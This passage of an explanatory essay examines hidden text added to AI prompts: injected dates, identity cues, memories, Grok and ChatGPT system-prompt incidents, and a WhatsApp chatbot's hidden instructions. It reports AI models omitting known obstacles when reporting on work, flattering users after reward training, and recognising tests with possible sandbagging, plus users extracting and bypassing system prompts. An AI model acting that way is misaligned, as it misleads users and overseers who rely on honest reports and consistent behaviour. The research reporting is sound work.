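In a simplified example, the developer told four models to behave as though the date was February 6, 2026, and then asked each for the date. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash all gave February 6. GPT-5 mini gave February 12, the date in its hidden message. It explained that it was following the system message, which conflicted with a developer instruction.

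This was one informal run with one wording and apparently one reply per model, so it can't provide a compliance rate for any of them. It also may not have given all four models conflicting dates. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI was the only provider that supplied the date through its API. If that was still true in February, the two Gemini models had no other date to follow. The GPT-5.2 message posted in the same thread also has no date line, though the copy may be incomplete. Only GPT-5 mini clearly received conflicting dates.

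It is debatable whether GPT-5 mini chose correctly. OpenAI's ranking supports the model's explanation. But the "Current date" line is information, not an instruction. A model can know that today is February 12 and still follow a developer's instruction to behave as though it is February 6. On this reading, the date and the instruction did not conflict, and GPT-5 mini disobeyed a legitimate developer instruction because it treated the date as an instruction too.

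The developer complained that some models get confused by the second date and others don't, so a test of scheduling also measures how each model resolves contradictions. The agent would rarely need to do that in normal use, because the hidden date and the developer's date would usually agree.

### When a search tool brings its own date

The same model can follow either date depending on what else is in the request. A developer reported this in August 2026 in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*. The developer was in Bogotá, five hours behind UTC, at about 10:40 p.m. on Thursday, August 13, when it was already Friday in UTC.

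The developer put the local date and time in the system message and asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, for the date. It correctly answered Thursday, August 13. The developer then sent the same request with OpenAI's web search tool attached. The model did not use the tool, but it answered Friday, August 14. The input had grown from 61 tokens to 4,497. When the developer asked whether the context contained any other statement about the date, the model quoted a sentence that the developer had not written and that gave Friday's date.

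The developer tried seven remedies, and none worked. They included stating that the developer's date was the authoritative local time, repeating it after the user's question, adding the offset from UTC, and setting the search tool's location option to Bogotá. Using more reasoning or an older version of the tool made no difference either.

This is stronger evidence than the four-model test because the developer changed one thing at a time, gave the exact request so others could repeat it, and found the same behavior at two levels of reasoning. It is still one developer's report about one model. The quoted sentence comes from the model's description of its own input, but the change in the answer doesn't depend on that quotation.

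Both dates were correct, one in Bogotá and the other in UTC, and a time zone label should have been enough to reconcile them. In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to add a date or time zone when an app needs the user's local date. The Bogotá developer did that with the next generation of models, but it failed once the search tool was attached.

In a place five hours behind UTC, the UTC date is a day ahead from 7 p.m. to midnight every day. On the US West Coast in winter, the mismatch starts at 4 p.m. and lasts eight hours. Places ahead of UTC have the opposite problem in the morning, when the model would use the previous day's date. The Bogotá developer had records of real conversations in which the model wrote the next day's date into plan titles and reminder confirmations. If Tallybook attached the same tool, a customer in New York who asked about "this year" on the evening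 of December 31 could get an answer about the wrong tax year.

### A simulation that the date gave away

The hidden date caused a different problem for Andon Labs, which runs tests in which a model manages a small simulated business. The company wants the model to behave as it would in a real one. One simulation had a start date of August 10, 2026, but GPT-5 mini noticed that its system date was September 17, 2025, and considered asking the user whether to "simulate starting from August 10, 2026".

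In another excerpt, the model wrote that the simulation seemed simplified, because suppliers would accept payment details by email and deliver the goods. Andon Labs concluded that once a model identifies its environment as a simulation, it starts to question other parts of it. The company was worried because models can behave differently when they recognize a test, and some may deliberately perform worse, which researchers call sandbagging.

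The excerpts show that GPT-5 mini noticed the mismatch. They don't show that its performance changed or that the date caused its other suspicions, which the suppliers' simple behavior might have raised anyway. To measure the date's effect, Andon Labs could run the simulation twice, once with its usual date and once starting on the real date. The second run would remove the contradiction without OpenAI's help.

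A reader suggested a similar permanent solution, replacing the simulation's date with today's date every time. Andon Labs had considered this but rejected it because it would then be unable to repeat the same test on later models. The tests across dates also found that changing the date can itself move scores slightly. Another reader objected that newer models would recognize any fixed date as out of date. Andon Labs replied that it sets the simulation in the future, but this only postpones the problem, since August 10, 2026 has now passed.

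The hidden date gives the model direct evidence against a developer's simulation, in a message that it has learned to trust over the developer's. Removing the date would not guarantee a convincing simulation, though. Gemini 3 suspected a test even when its prompt contained the true date, so a model may also doubt a false date that nothing contradicts.

An OpenAI employee asked Andon Labs whether an API setting to override the date would solve the problem, and promised to take "a serious look" at it. The employee generally supported giving people more control but worried that dozens of small options would make the API confusing. When Andon Labs asked again, the employee said the change would not come soon. The API team mostly favored it but had higher priorities.

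### Dates that developers can switch off

Other companies give developers a simple way to choose whether an agent receives the date. Fish Audio, which runs a platform for voice agents, gives new agents the current date and time by default. Its documentation explains how to set the time zone or turn the feature off, for example when an agent role-plays in a fictional year or the prompt states its own date. Algolia's *Experimental features* describes a similar setting that is off by default. Developers can turn on the date alone or add the time to the minute.

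Both companies build on language models, so their switches control only the text the companies add. If the underlying model's provider adds its own hidden date, turning off the platform's date would not remove it.

Anthropic lists no date in the text its API adds for tools. Developers can edit the date line themselves in open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss models. A developer who needs a fixed date can therefore use an OpenAI model if they run it themselves.

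OpenAI has also made time information optional in some of its newer products. In Codex, its coding agent, developers can turn on a clock tool and reminders that give the model the current UTC time before each request. Vaughan (2026), in *Giving Codex CLI a Clock*, points out that without them a phrase such as "this sprint" has no fixed meaning for the model. The reminders use only UTC, so they have the same time zone problem as the search tool. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI added similar reminders, off by default, to its Agents API, according to its *Changelog*.

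None of this is the override that Andon Labs requested. The changelog entries from late May to November 5, 2026 list no setting to change or remove the hidden date. OpenAI's guide to its next generation of models, *Using GPT-6*, mentions neither an injected date nor a way to override one. In August, the Bogotá developer was still asking for a documented override or, failing that, a note in the documentation that attaching web search adds a date.

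GPT-6 Astra also gives developers less control over other conditions of a test, since it does not accept a custom temperature or return logprobs.

For now, the best precaution for a developer who needs a particular date is to ask the model what day it is with all the product's tools enabled. The Bogotá developer's first request, made without the search tool, would have passed this check, and the second, made with it, would have failed. Replacing OpenAI's search tool with the developer's own might also avoid the added text, though nobody in the thread reported testing this.

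## The same fact placed in the system prompt or in the user's message

A hidden date is the same for everyone using a chatbot at a given moment, but other injected context describes the individual user, including their age, religion or health. The fact that a user is Christian, for example, can appear in the user's own message or in the system prompt, where software has added it. In *Position is Power*, Neumann and colleagues tested whether the placement changes the model's answers.

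### Moving an identity between messages

The experiment covered six models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash 8B. The researchers chose 50 identities in six categories, based on the sensitive data that the EU's privacy law (the GDPR) specially protects: race, political opinion, religion, union membership, health, and sex life or orientation.

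The identity appeared either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and a control condition left it out. Two other conditions replaced the label with hints. Instead of naming Islam, for example, the prompt mentioned someone who enjoys recitations of the Qur'an, fasts during Ramadan and celebrates Eid al-Fitr.

In the first task, each model described all 50 groups to each of the 50 audiences, or 2,500 descriptions per condition. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists to a socialist.

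| | Identity in the system prompt | Identity in the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | You are talking to a socialist. Answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". | You are a helpful assistant. |
| User's message | Write 200 words on people who identify as centrists. | I am a socialist. Write 200 words on people who identify as centrists. |
| Result | Centrists claim to be moderate but "serve to maintain the status quo" and its inequality. | Centrists take ideas from left and right and "value pragmatism over ideological purity". |

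(The prompts are slightly shortened, and both system prompts also told the model not to refuse.) When the system prompt named a nationalist instead, Claude described centrists as lacking courage and conviction. A user who identified as a nationalist in their own message got nearly the same neutral description as the socialist.

### How the descriptions differed

A separate program scored how negative each description was, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each described group *j*, the researchers took the gap between the most and least negative scores that it received across all audiences *i*:

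B_j = max_i s_ij − min_i s_ij

They averaged these gaps over the 50 groups and subtracted the average for the user's message from the average for the system prompt. Suppose the harshest description of centrists scored 0.80 and the mildest 0.10 with the identity in the system prompt, compared with 0.30 and 0.10 with it in the user's message. The gaps would be 0.70 and 0.20, and the difference for centrists would be 0.50. These are the actual averages:

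| Provider | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

The effect for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a third of the scale, while GPT-4o mini shows none, although the paper's text reports higher bias from system prompts in all six models. Hints had a weaker effect than labels. With hints, the difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 0.166, and the system prompt no longer produced the wider gap for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B.

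This measure, like the gap between the best and worst dates of the year, depends on two extreme scores, so a single odd description can widen it. The paper reports how much the gaps varied between groups, but it doesn't report a significance test of the difference between positions.

### How the rankings differed

In the second task, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as loans, housing vouchers and evacuations. In the organ transplant scenario, patient A is in critical condition, B has an excellent donor match, C has waited a long time, and D has limited support after surgery. The patients are otherwise alike.

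Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. The first reply also imitated Black American speech, beginning "A'ight, so we talkin' 'bout organ transplants", while the second was in standard English.

Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The two rankings of four patients agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one (B and C), so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

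Stating the identity outright in the system prompt moved rankings further from the control than stating it in the user's message, in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the paper also describes the two deviations as similar in size, and when the identity was only hinted at, the user's message had the larger effect in the larger models. Comparing the two positions directly gave an average tau below 1 for every model, meaning the rankings did not always match.

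That last result is weak evidence that identity matters, because almost any edit to a prompt changes some answers, as the tests with dates showed. The study has one ranking per identity and scenario, and no test of moving an irrelevant sentence between the two messages. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the disagreement is due to the user's identity.

In the ranking experiment, the identity belongs to the official who asks for help, and the patients have no race, religion or politics. The experiment shows that an official's identity can affect the order in which a model ranks other people, which would still be a problem. It cannot show that a model gives Black patients lower priority.

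### The extra instruction

A more basic difficulty is that the prompts in the table differ in more than placement. The system prompt states the identity and also tells the model to answer in keeping with it, while the user's message only states the identity. A model that writes a socialist critique of centrists after the system prompt may just be following that instruction.

This could also explain why the larger models showed bigger differences, if they follow instructions better. The wording was also ambiguous. Some replies, mostly from the smaller models, began as though the model itself had the identity, for example by speaking as someone with a chronic illness. To separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of its position, the researchers would have to include the instruction in both versions or in neither.

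A later study, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), comes close to this. It used nearly matching sentences, such as "The user is Black" in the system prompt and "I am Black" in the user's message, with five wordings of each. It tested seven models on 1,666 questions and collected about 10.5 million replies, including those from its tests of names and earlier conversations.

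They found the opposite pattern. Stating the identity in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 combinations of task and type of identity (age, gender or race), the most of any method. In their pairwise comparisons, at least one pair of groups differs significantly in 19 combinations with the user's message and 10 with the system prompt. The differences were also larger:

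| Difference between groups | System prompt | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended salary, age 55 and over compared with 18–34 | $5,286 more | $7,849 more |
| Advice to seek medical care, Black compared with White | 5.3 points more often | 8.9 points more often |
| Favorable answers about government benefits, non-binary compared with male | 2.7 points more often | 7.3 points more often |

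These outcomes come closer to testing fairness than the tone of a description does, because the salary questions already state the applicant's education and experience, and doctors had checked that the right answers to the medical questions don't depend on the user's group. Even so, when a model sends one group to a doctor more often, it isn't obvious which group is worse off.

Weeber and colleagues write that their result contradicts the earlier one, but the two studies used different tasks and shared only one model, GPT-4o mini. Neumann's group found no difference in descriptions for that model. I think the extra instruction is the most likely reason for the conflict, though nobody has tested this directly.

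### Which message, or how close to the question

A text's "position" can mean which message contains it or where it sits relative to the question. Ni (2026) separated the two in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, using the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B and 300 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in every screening run. Ni added a note recommending a wrong answer and counted how often the model then got the question wrong.

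Moving the note from the end of the system message to the top of the user's message raised the error rate by 3.4 points, or by 5.6 points if the note included a false argument. Moving it past the question, to just before the model answers, raised the error rate by 7.8 points for the bare note but lowered it by 27.3 points for the note with the false argument, so text closer to the answer does not always have more influence.

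Both identity studies put the identity before the question, whether it appears in the system prompt or the user's message. They therefore mainly compare putting it in one message with putting it in the other, and that choice made only a small difference in Ni's experiment. This counts somewhat against one explanation Weeber and colleagues give for their result, that the user's message has more effect because it comes later. Their other explanation is that a model treats an identity the user volunteers as a request for a tailored answer. Ni's evidence comes from one model and concerns bad advice, so it isn't enough to choose between the two explanations.

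The effect of moving text also depends on the model, so an operator can't assume that a result for one model will hold after switching to another. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) moved the same block of rules for an essay from the system prompt to the user's message. Claude Haiku then followed the rules 6.6 points more often and Gemini Flash 8.7 points less often, while Sonnet 5 showed no clear change.

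### Two companies writing one prompt

Because of the extra instruction, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position. But it does illustrate a risk in real products, where a provider and an operator can each add text without seeing the other's. Suppose a provider's memory feature adds "The user is a socialist", and Tallybook's prompt tells the model to respect each customer's outlook. Each sentence looks harmless, but together they resemble the system prompt that produced the hostile description of centrists.

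Testing the sentences separately could miss an interaction between them. Suppose 2% of replies take a political side with neither sentence, 3% with the memory alone, 3% with the instruction alone, and 30% with both. If the two effects added up, the combined figure would be 4%. The remaining 26 points come from the interaction, which neither company would find by testing only its own text.

If Tallybook noticed the problem, it could remove its own instruction and see whether the slant disappeared. But it could not remove the provider's line, and might not know that the line existed. Neumann and colleagues ask whether a company in this position should be responsible only for its own text or also for how that text combines with other text. Their experiment doesn't measure such combinations, because they wrote both sentences themselves and put them in the same system prompt.

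### Memories and user profiles

Products store the kind of detail these experiments use. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers. For 96% of these memories, they found no explicit request from the user to remember anything. Only 7% of the memories contained data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, but 54% of participants had at least one such memory, most often about health. OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks.

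These figures are approximate because GPT-4o did the labeling and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on average. The volunteers were regular users with at least 100 conversations each, so occasional users probably have fewer memories.

It is less clear how many products tell a model to stay true to a user's identity. Neumann's group has since analyzed 1,309 real system prompts and studied users, according to its research center, RC Trust (2026). Counting how many of those prompts contain similar instructions would show how realistic the original wording was.

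In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-5.2, on questions about health, salaries and the law. They placed lines styled as stored memories, such as "[MEMORY: User is a Black male]", before the questions and compared these lines with other demographic cues, namely names, dialect and earlier conversations.

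For each question, the study measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one given without any cue. The changes had a correlation of about 0.98 when Black and White users were given the same type of cue, but only 0.66 when different types of cue were used for the same group. Much of the change therefore seems to come from the form of the added text, and less from the group it indicates, so an experiment on identity needs an irrelevant sentence for comparison. The correlation can be high even when there is a constant gap between groups, and explicit labels separated the groups more than names did. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues favored Black users and others favored White users.

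The socialist example also points to the problem of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user too readily. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using two weeks of real conversations from 38 students. They gave models a memory profile of each student and then asked for advice on personal conflicts. The profiles increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not significantly change it in GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

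*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of such agreement by 6.97 points. Earlier conversations also raised it, even when they came from a different invented user, while long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly. So neither the length of the added text nor an accurate match with the user explains the increase. The profiles were synthetic, so the size of the effect could differ with the shorter, messier memories that real products store.

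## Prompt changes that altered Grok and ChatGPT for all users in 2025

The researchers in these experiments edited prompts in their own tests, where they could compare answers with and without the edit. When a company edits the prompt of a running product, it changes the answers for everyone who uses it, often without an announcement. This happened at least three times in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. People can use Grok privately or mention it in a post on X, Musk's social network, where it replies in public.

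### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

On February 23, 2025, an X user who posts as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of instructions from Grok 3, xAI's newest model. They included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line came from the part of the prompt that handles search results, according to Latin Times, so it would have affected which sources Grok relied on more than its tone. Getting the text took no special skill, since a user asked Grok to print all the instructions it followed when answering who spreads the most disinformation on X, eWeek reported.

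Chatbots can recite their prompts inaccurately, but Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led the company's engineering, confirmed that this line was real. He attributed it to an employee who had not asked anyone for confirmation. In a separate post, which Fortune (2025) quoted, he said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to his posts in Windows Central, xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, Musk was not involved, and the episode showed the value of keeping prompts open.

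In February, Grok's instructions were "open" only in the sense that xAI did not stop Grok from reciting them, so to find the line, someone had to ask Grok the right question while it was in place. xAI began publishing the instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after the next incident in May.

Nobody outside xAI knows exactly when the line was added, but Grok 3 had come out the week before, so it can have been in the prompt for about a week at most. It's unclear how much the line changed Grok's answers, since nobody compared them with and without it. It was not a complete block, since VentureBeat reported that Walls briefly got Grok past it and received a profane attack on both men.

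### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

Users could notice the second change without an extracted prompt. On Wednesday, May 14, Grok's public replies on X kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever the question. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a similar reply to a question about another player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

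xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Its statement late on Thursday, which Gizmodo quoted, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X, made at about 3:15 a.m. PST on May 14. The change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not quote the instruction or name the person who added it, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not say what had happened to the personnel involved. Even the start time is uncertain by an hour, because California doesn't use PST in May.

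Grok's explanations conflicted. It told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept white genocide as real, according to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. But when CNBC asked, Grok denied that anyone had programmed it to promote such ideas, eWeek reported. If xAI had already removed the instruction by then, the denial may have been accurate about the prompt in use at the time.

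The abrupt start and end fit a prompt edit, which takes effect with the next request. Switching to another model and back could also explain the timing, but returning to one topic regardless of the question looks much more like the effect of an added instruction. xAI's account is therefore plausible, though only xAI has the logs that could confirm it.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It promised more checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. In February, Babuschkin had said the system was "working as it should" because users had caught an earlier problem, but less than three months later someone could still change Grok's public replies without approval.

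### July: old instructions return

By July, anyone could read Grok's published prompt. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* It also instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. On the morning of July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that users had noticed these edits and accused Grok of leaning right.

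That same Tuesday, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X, including generalizations about people with Jewish surnames and praise for Adolf Hitler. xAI first removed posts and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. The company then paused Grok's public replies, though people could still use Grok privately. On July 9, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

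xAI gave a different explanation on July 12. In Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traces the problem to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update affected code "upstream" of the X bot, meaning software that runs before the model receives its input, and it unexpectedly added a set of instructions that xAI had meant to retire. It was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on July 8.

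One of the old instructions told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Another told it to understand tone and context. xAI said the old code had made Grok susceptible to the X posts it was reading, including extremist ones. This is plausible because a model can pick up the tone of posts in its input. xAI removed the old code, reorganized the system and published the new prompt.

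The published prompt did little to help find this fault. When Quiroz-Gutierrez's story about the visible edits appeared, almost nine hours after the update went live, the upstream code was also adding other text. To learn whether the retired instructions, the weekend's edits or both caused the posts, xAI would have to run the bot with each set separately. Outsiders couldn't do this without the same model and code.

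The model's training may matter too. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, but Czopek concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed. On the day of xAI's apology, Musk wrote in a post reproduced by Maginative that it was hard to avoid both left-wing and "mechahitler" answers. He said he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Musk was describing a general difficulty, not necessarily the cause of the July 8 posts. Still, neither of the two quoted instructions about political correctness mentions Hitler. The instructions called for a kind of bluntness, and the content came from the model's training or from the posts it read.

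### ChatGPT's flattery in April

In April 2025, ChatGPT began to praise almost anything its users said after an update to GPT-4o, one of its models. OpenAI completed the update on Friday, April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce this behavior. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

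On April 29, Willison (2025) quoted an early explanation from Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee. McLaughlin wrote that OpenAI had launched the update with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had now "found an antidote". Willison asked whether anyone had copies of the prompt from before and after the fix. The user @elder_plinius, who specializes in getting models to break their rules, had extracted both.

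| Subject | Reported instruction before the fix | Reported instruction after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Adapt to the user's tone and preferences; "try to match the user's vibe" | Be warm but honest, direct and professional |
| Content | Respond to what the user provides and show genuine curiosity | "Avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" |

Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" instruction did not cause the problem, and that other observers had reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. The two versions of the prompt seem to support McLaughlin's account because a model told to match its users might well end up agreeing with them, and the new text mentions the problem directly. But the edit was a temporary measure while OpenAI restored the older model.

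In a post-mortem published on May 2, OpenAI attributed the flattery to training. In the relevant stage of training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

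The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI wrote only that each "may have played a part". It called this an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model with one change left out at a time, which would have tested the explanation directly. The training account is still OpenAI's own diagnosis, but it is better supported than McLaughlin's brief post because OpenAI had more time to investigate and its lasting fix was to restore the old model.

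OpenAI had also missed the problem before launch. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard behavior tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

### Why a successful fix does not identify the cause

A prompt can counteract a habit that came from training, so a prompt change that fixes a problem doesn't prove that the old prompt caused it. Suppose the old GPT-4o opened 10% of its replies with a compliment and the updated model did so in 40%, though the old prompt had played no part in the increase. The odds of a compliment would have risen sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. If a new instruction against flattery then divided the odds by six, compliments would fall back to 10%.

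To find the cause, OpenAI would need to test both models with both prompts. The table continues the invented example.

| Model | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10% | 2% |
| After the update | 40% | 10% |

Comparing the two figures in the bottom row shows that the new prompt works, but not why compliments had become more common. Comparing the two in the left-hand column does show why, because they have the same prompt and different models. ChatGPT users could not choose the combination of prompt and model. OpenAI also began restoring the old model within about a day of editing the prompt, so someone who compared ChatGPT on Saturday and Wednesday would have measured the combined effect of both fixes.

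The "vibe" instruction was in the prompt before the sudden change, which is good evidence that it didn't cause the change alone, but it could have contributed. The older model might have responded to it by matching the user's tone, while the updated model responded by agreeing with the user. In that case the harm would come from combining the instruction with the update, as with the two harmless-looking sentences in Tallybook's prompt, and McLaughlin's account would be partly right. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't report a test of this.

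Similarly, removing the retired instructions could have stopped Grok's antisemitic posts in July even if another model would have followed those instructions without praising Hitler.

### Prompts as quick patches

A company can edit a system prompt in minutes and apply it to the next request, whereas changing a model's behavior through training takes much longer. This makes a prompt edit an attractive first response to a problem, even when the company knows the prompt didn't cause it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of the April problem, lists changes to both training and system prompts among its planned remedies.

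A stranger patch appeared a year later in the coding agent Codex. Its instructions for GPT-5.5 included the line "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", which Willison (2026) quoted on April 28. The ban extended to other animals and creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that OpenAI had posted the text on GitHub, so nobody had to extract it.

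OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) followed a day later. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Much of this came from "Nerdy", an optional personality with its own system prompt. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

Although these figures link the habit to the Nerdy prompt, the passages OpenAI quotes from it ask for playful language and don't mention goblins. OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward signal used to train the Nerdy style tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. As training went on, the words also became more common in answers written without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that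 the model had learned the habit under the Nerdy prompt and carried it over to other prompts.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention goblins.

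The company also published a command that starts Codex without the ban. Outsiders can use it to give the same model the same tasks with and without the instruction and count the creatures it mentions. This comparison, which ChatGPT users could not make in April 2025, would show how well the ban works and whether GPT-5.5 still has the habit without it. Finding the source of the habit required access to OpenAI's training data and rewards.

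In November 2026, OpenAI used the same approach for a more serious fault. GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card (OpenAI's safety report) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). For example, an agent might not mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* states that added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

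A stray mention of goblins does little harm, but a user who isn't told about a missing file may rely on work that the agent never properly did. The patch also applies only to Codex. Operators who build other products on GPT-6.2 Astra write their own instructions and may need to include a similar one, so a good result in Codex would not show that the model reports obstacles reliably elsewhere.

### What outsiders could find out

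Users found all three Grok problems, and they complained about ChatGPT's flattery while OpenAI was still studying it. Beyond that, they could learn more in some cases than in others.

| Change | Exact text | Person responsible | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February | Users extracted the line and xAI confirmed it | An unnamed employee, according to xAI | A week at most |
| ChatGPT, April | A user extracted both versions of the prompt | OpenAI named nobody | About two days from full release to the prompt fix |
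| Grok, May | xAI described the instruction without quoting it | xAI named nobody | A few hours, judging by the replies |
| Grok, July | xAI released instructions that it blamed | xAI named nobody | 16 hours, according to xAI |

Once a company replaces a system prompt, outsiders can no longer extract the old one from the model and must rely on saved copies. A copy shows what the prompt contained, but not who wrote it or whether a manager approved it. The public therefore can't check Babuschkin's account of the employee or his statement that Musk was not involved. Both may well be true, but the evidence would be in xAI's internal records.

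The number of people affected is just as hard to establish. OpenAI mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but that total does not show how many used the updated GPT-4o that weekend or how many received a noticeably worse reply. xAI's statements about the May and July incidents give times and causes but no count of users. Researchers could have counted Grok's public replies on X only if they had saved them before the deletions, and they had no way to count private conversations.

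These cases are also weak evidence of how often such changes happen. The May and July replies were easy to notice, and ChatGPT's flattery was obvious to many regular users. The February line could have kept removing sources from Grok's answers unnoticed if nobody had asked for the instructions. Automated tests that send the same questions every day might catch a less obvious change if the questions touch on the subject it affects.

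Public records reveal much more about changes to Codex. *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, a GitHub change submitted by the account sayan-oai, updates Codex's instructions for GPT-5.6. Anyone can see the edited files and the submitting account, though the submitter may not have written the instructions or decided to use them. According to the same record, the new instructions had already reached the main public code while stable copies of Codex still contained the older ones. Two people using the same model on the same day could therefore have had different instructions, depending on which version of Codex they had installed.

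## A WhatsApp support chatbot told what not to mention

Users noticed within hours when Grok brought up South Africa in replies about baseball. An instruction to leave something out is much harder to notice. On October 19, 2026, WIRED reported in *WhatsApp Help Pages Leaked Hidden Instructions for a Meta Chatbot* that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had instructed a support chatbot not to recommend privacy regulators to certain users.

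### Notes that visitors could not see

Redact, a company that sells software for deleting old posts and messages, found the instructions on October 8 in the code of WhatsApp's help pages. Browsers received the text with each page but did not display it. In *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, Redact's founder, Saltman (2026), says the company then read all 545 pages linked from the help center and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them.

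Most of the blocks were harmless. One told the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026). Two stood out:

| Help page | What visitors could read | What WhatsApp added for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting an account | WhatsApp removes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones generally after 120 days (365 in the US) | Give locked-out users these waiting periods. Do not recommend a regulator or using a different phone with an active number, and do not suggest that WhatsApp can delete the account manually. |
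| Reporting and blocking | Advice for law enforcement and for users in distress | If a user mentions lawyers, courts or legal action, do not cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, discuss its liability, or mention privacy laws such as the GDPR, even if the user raises them. |

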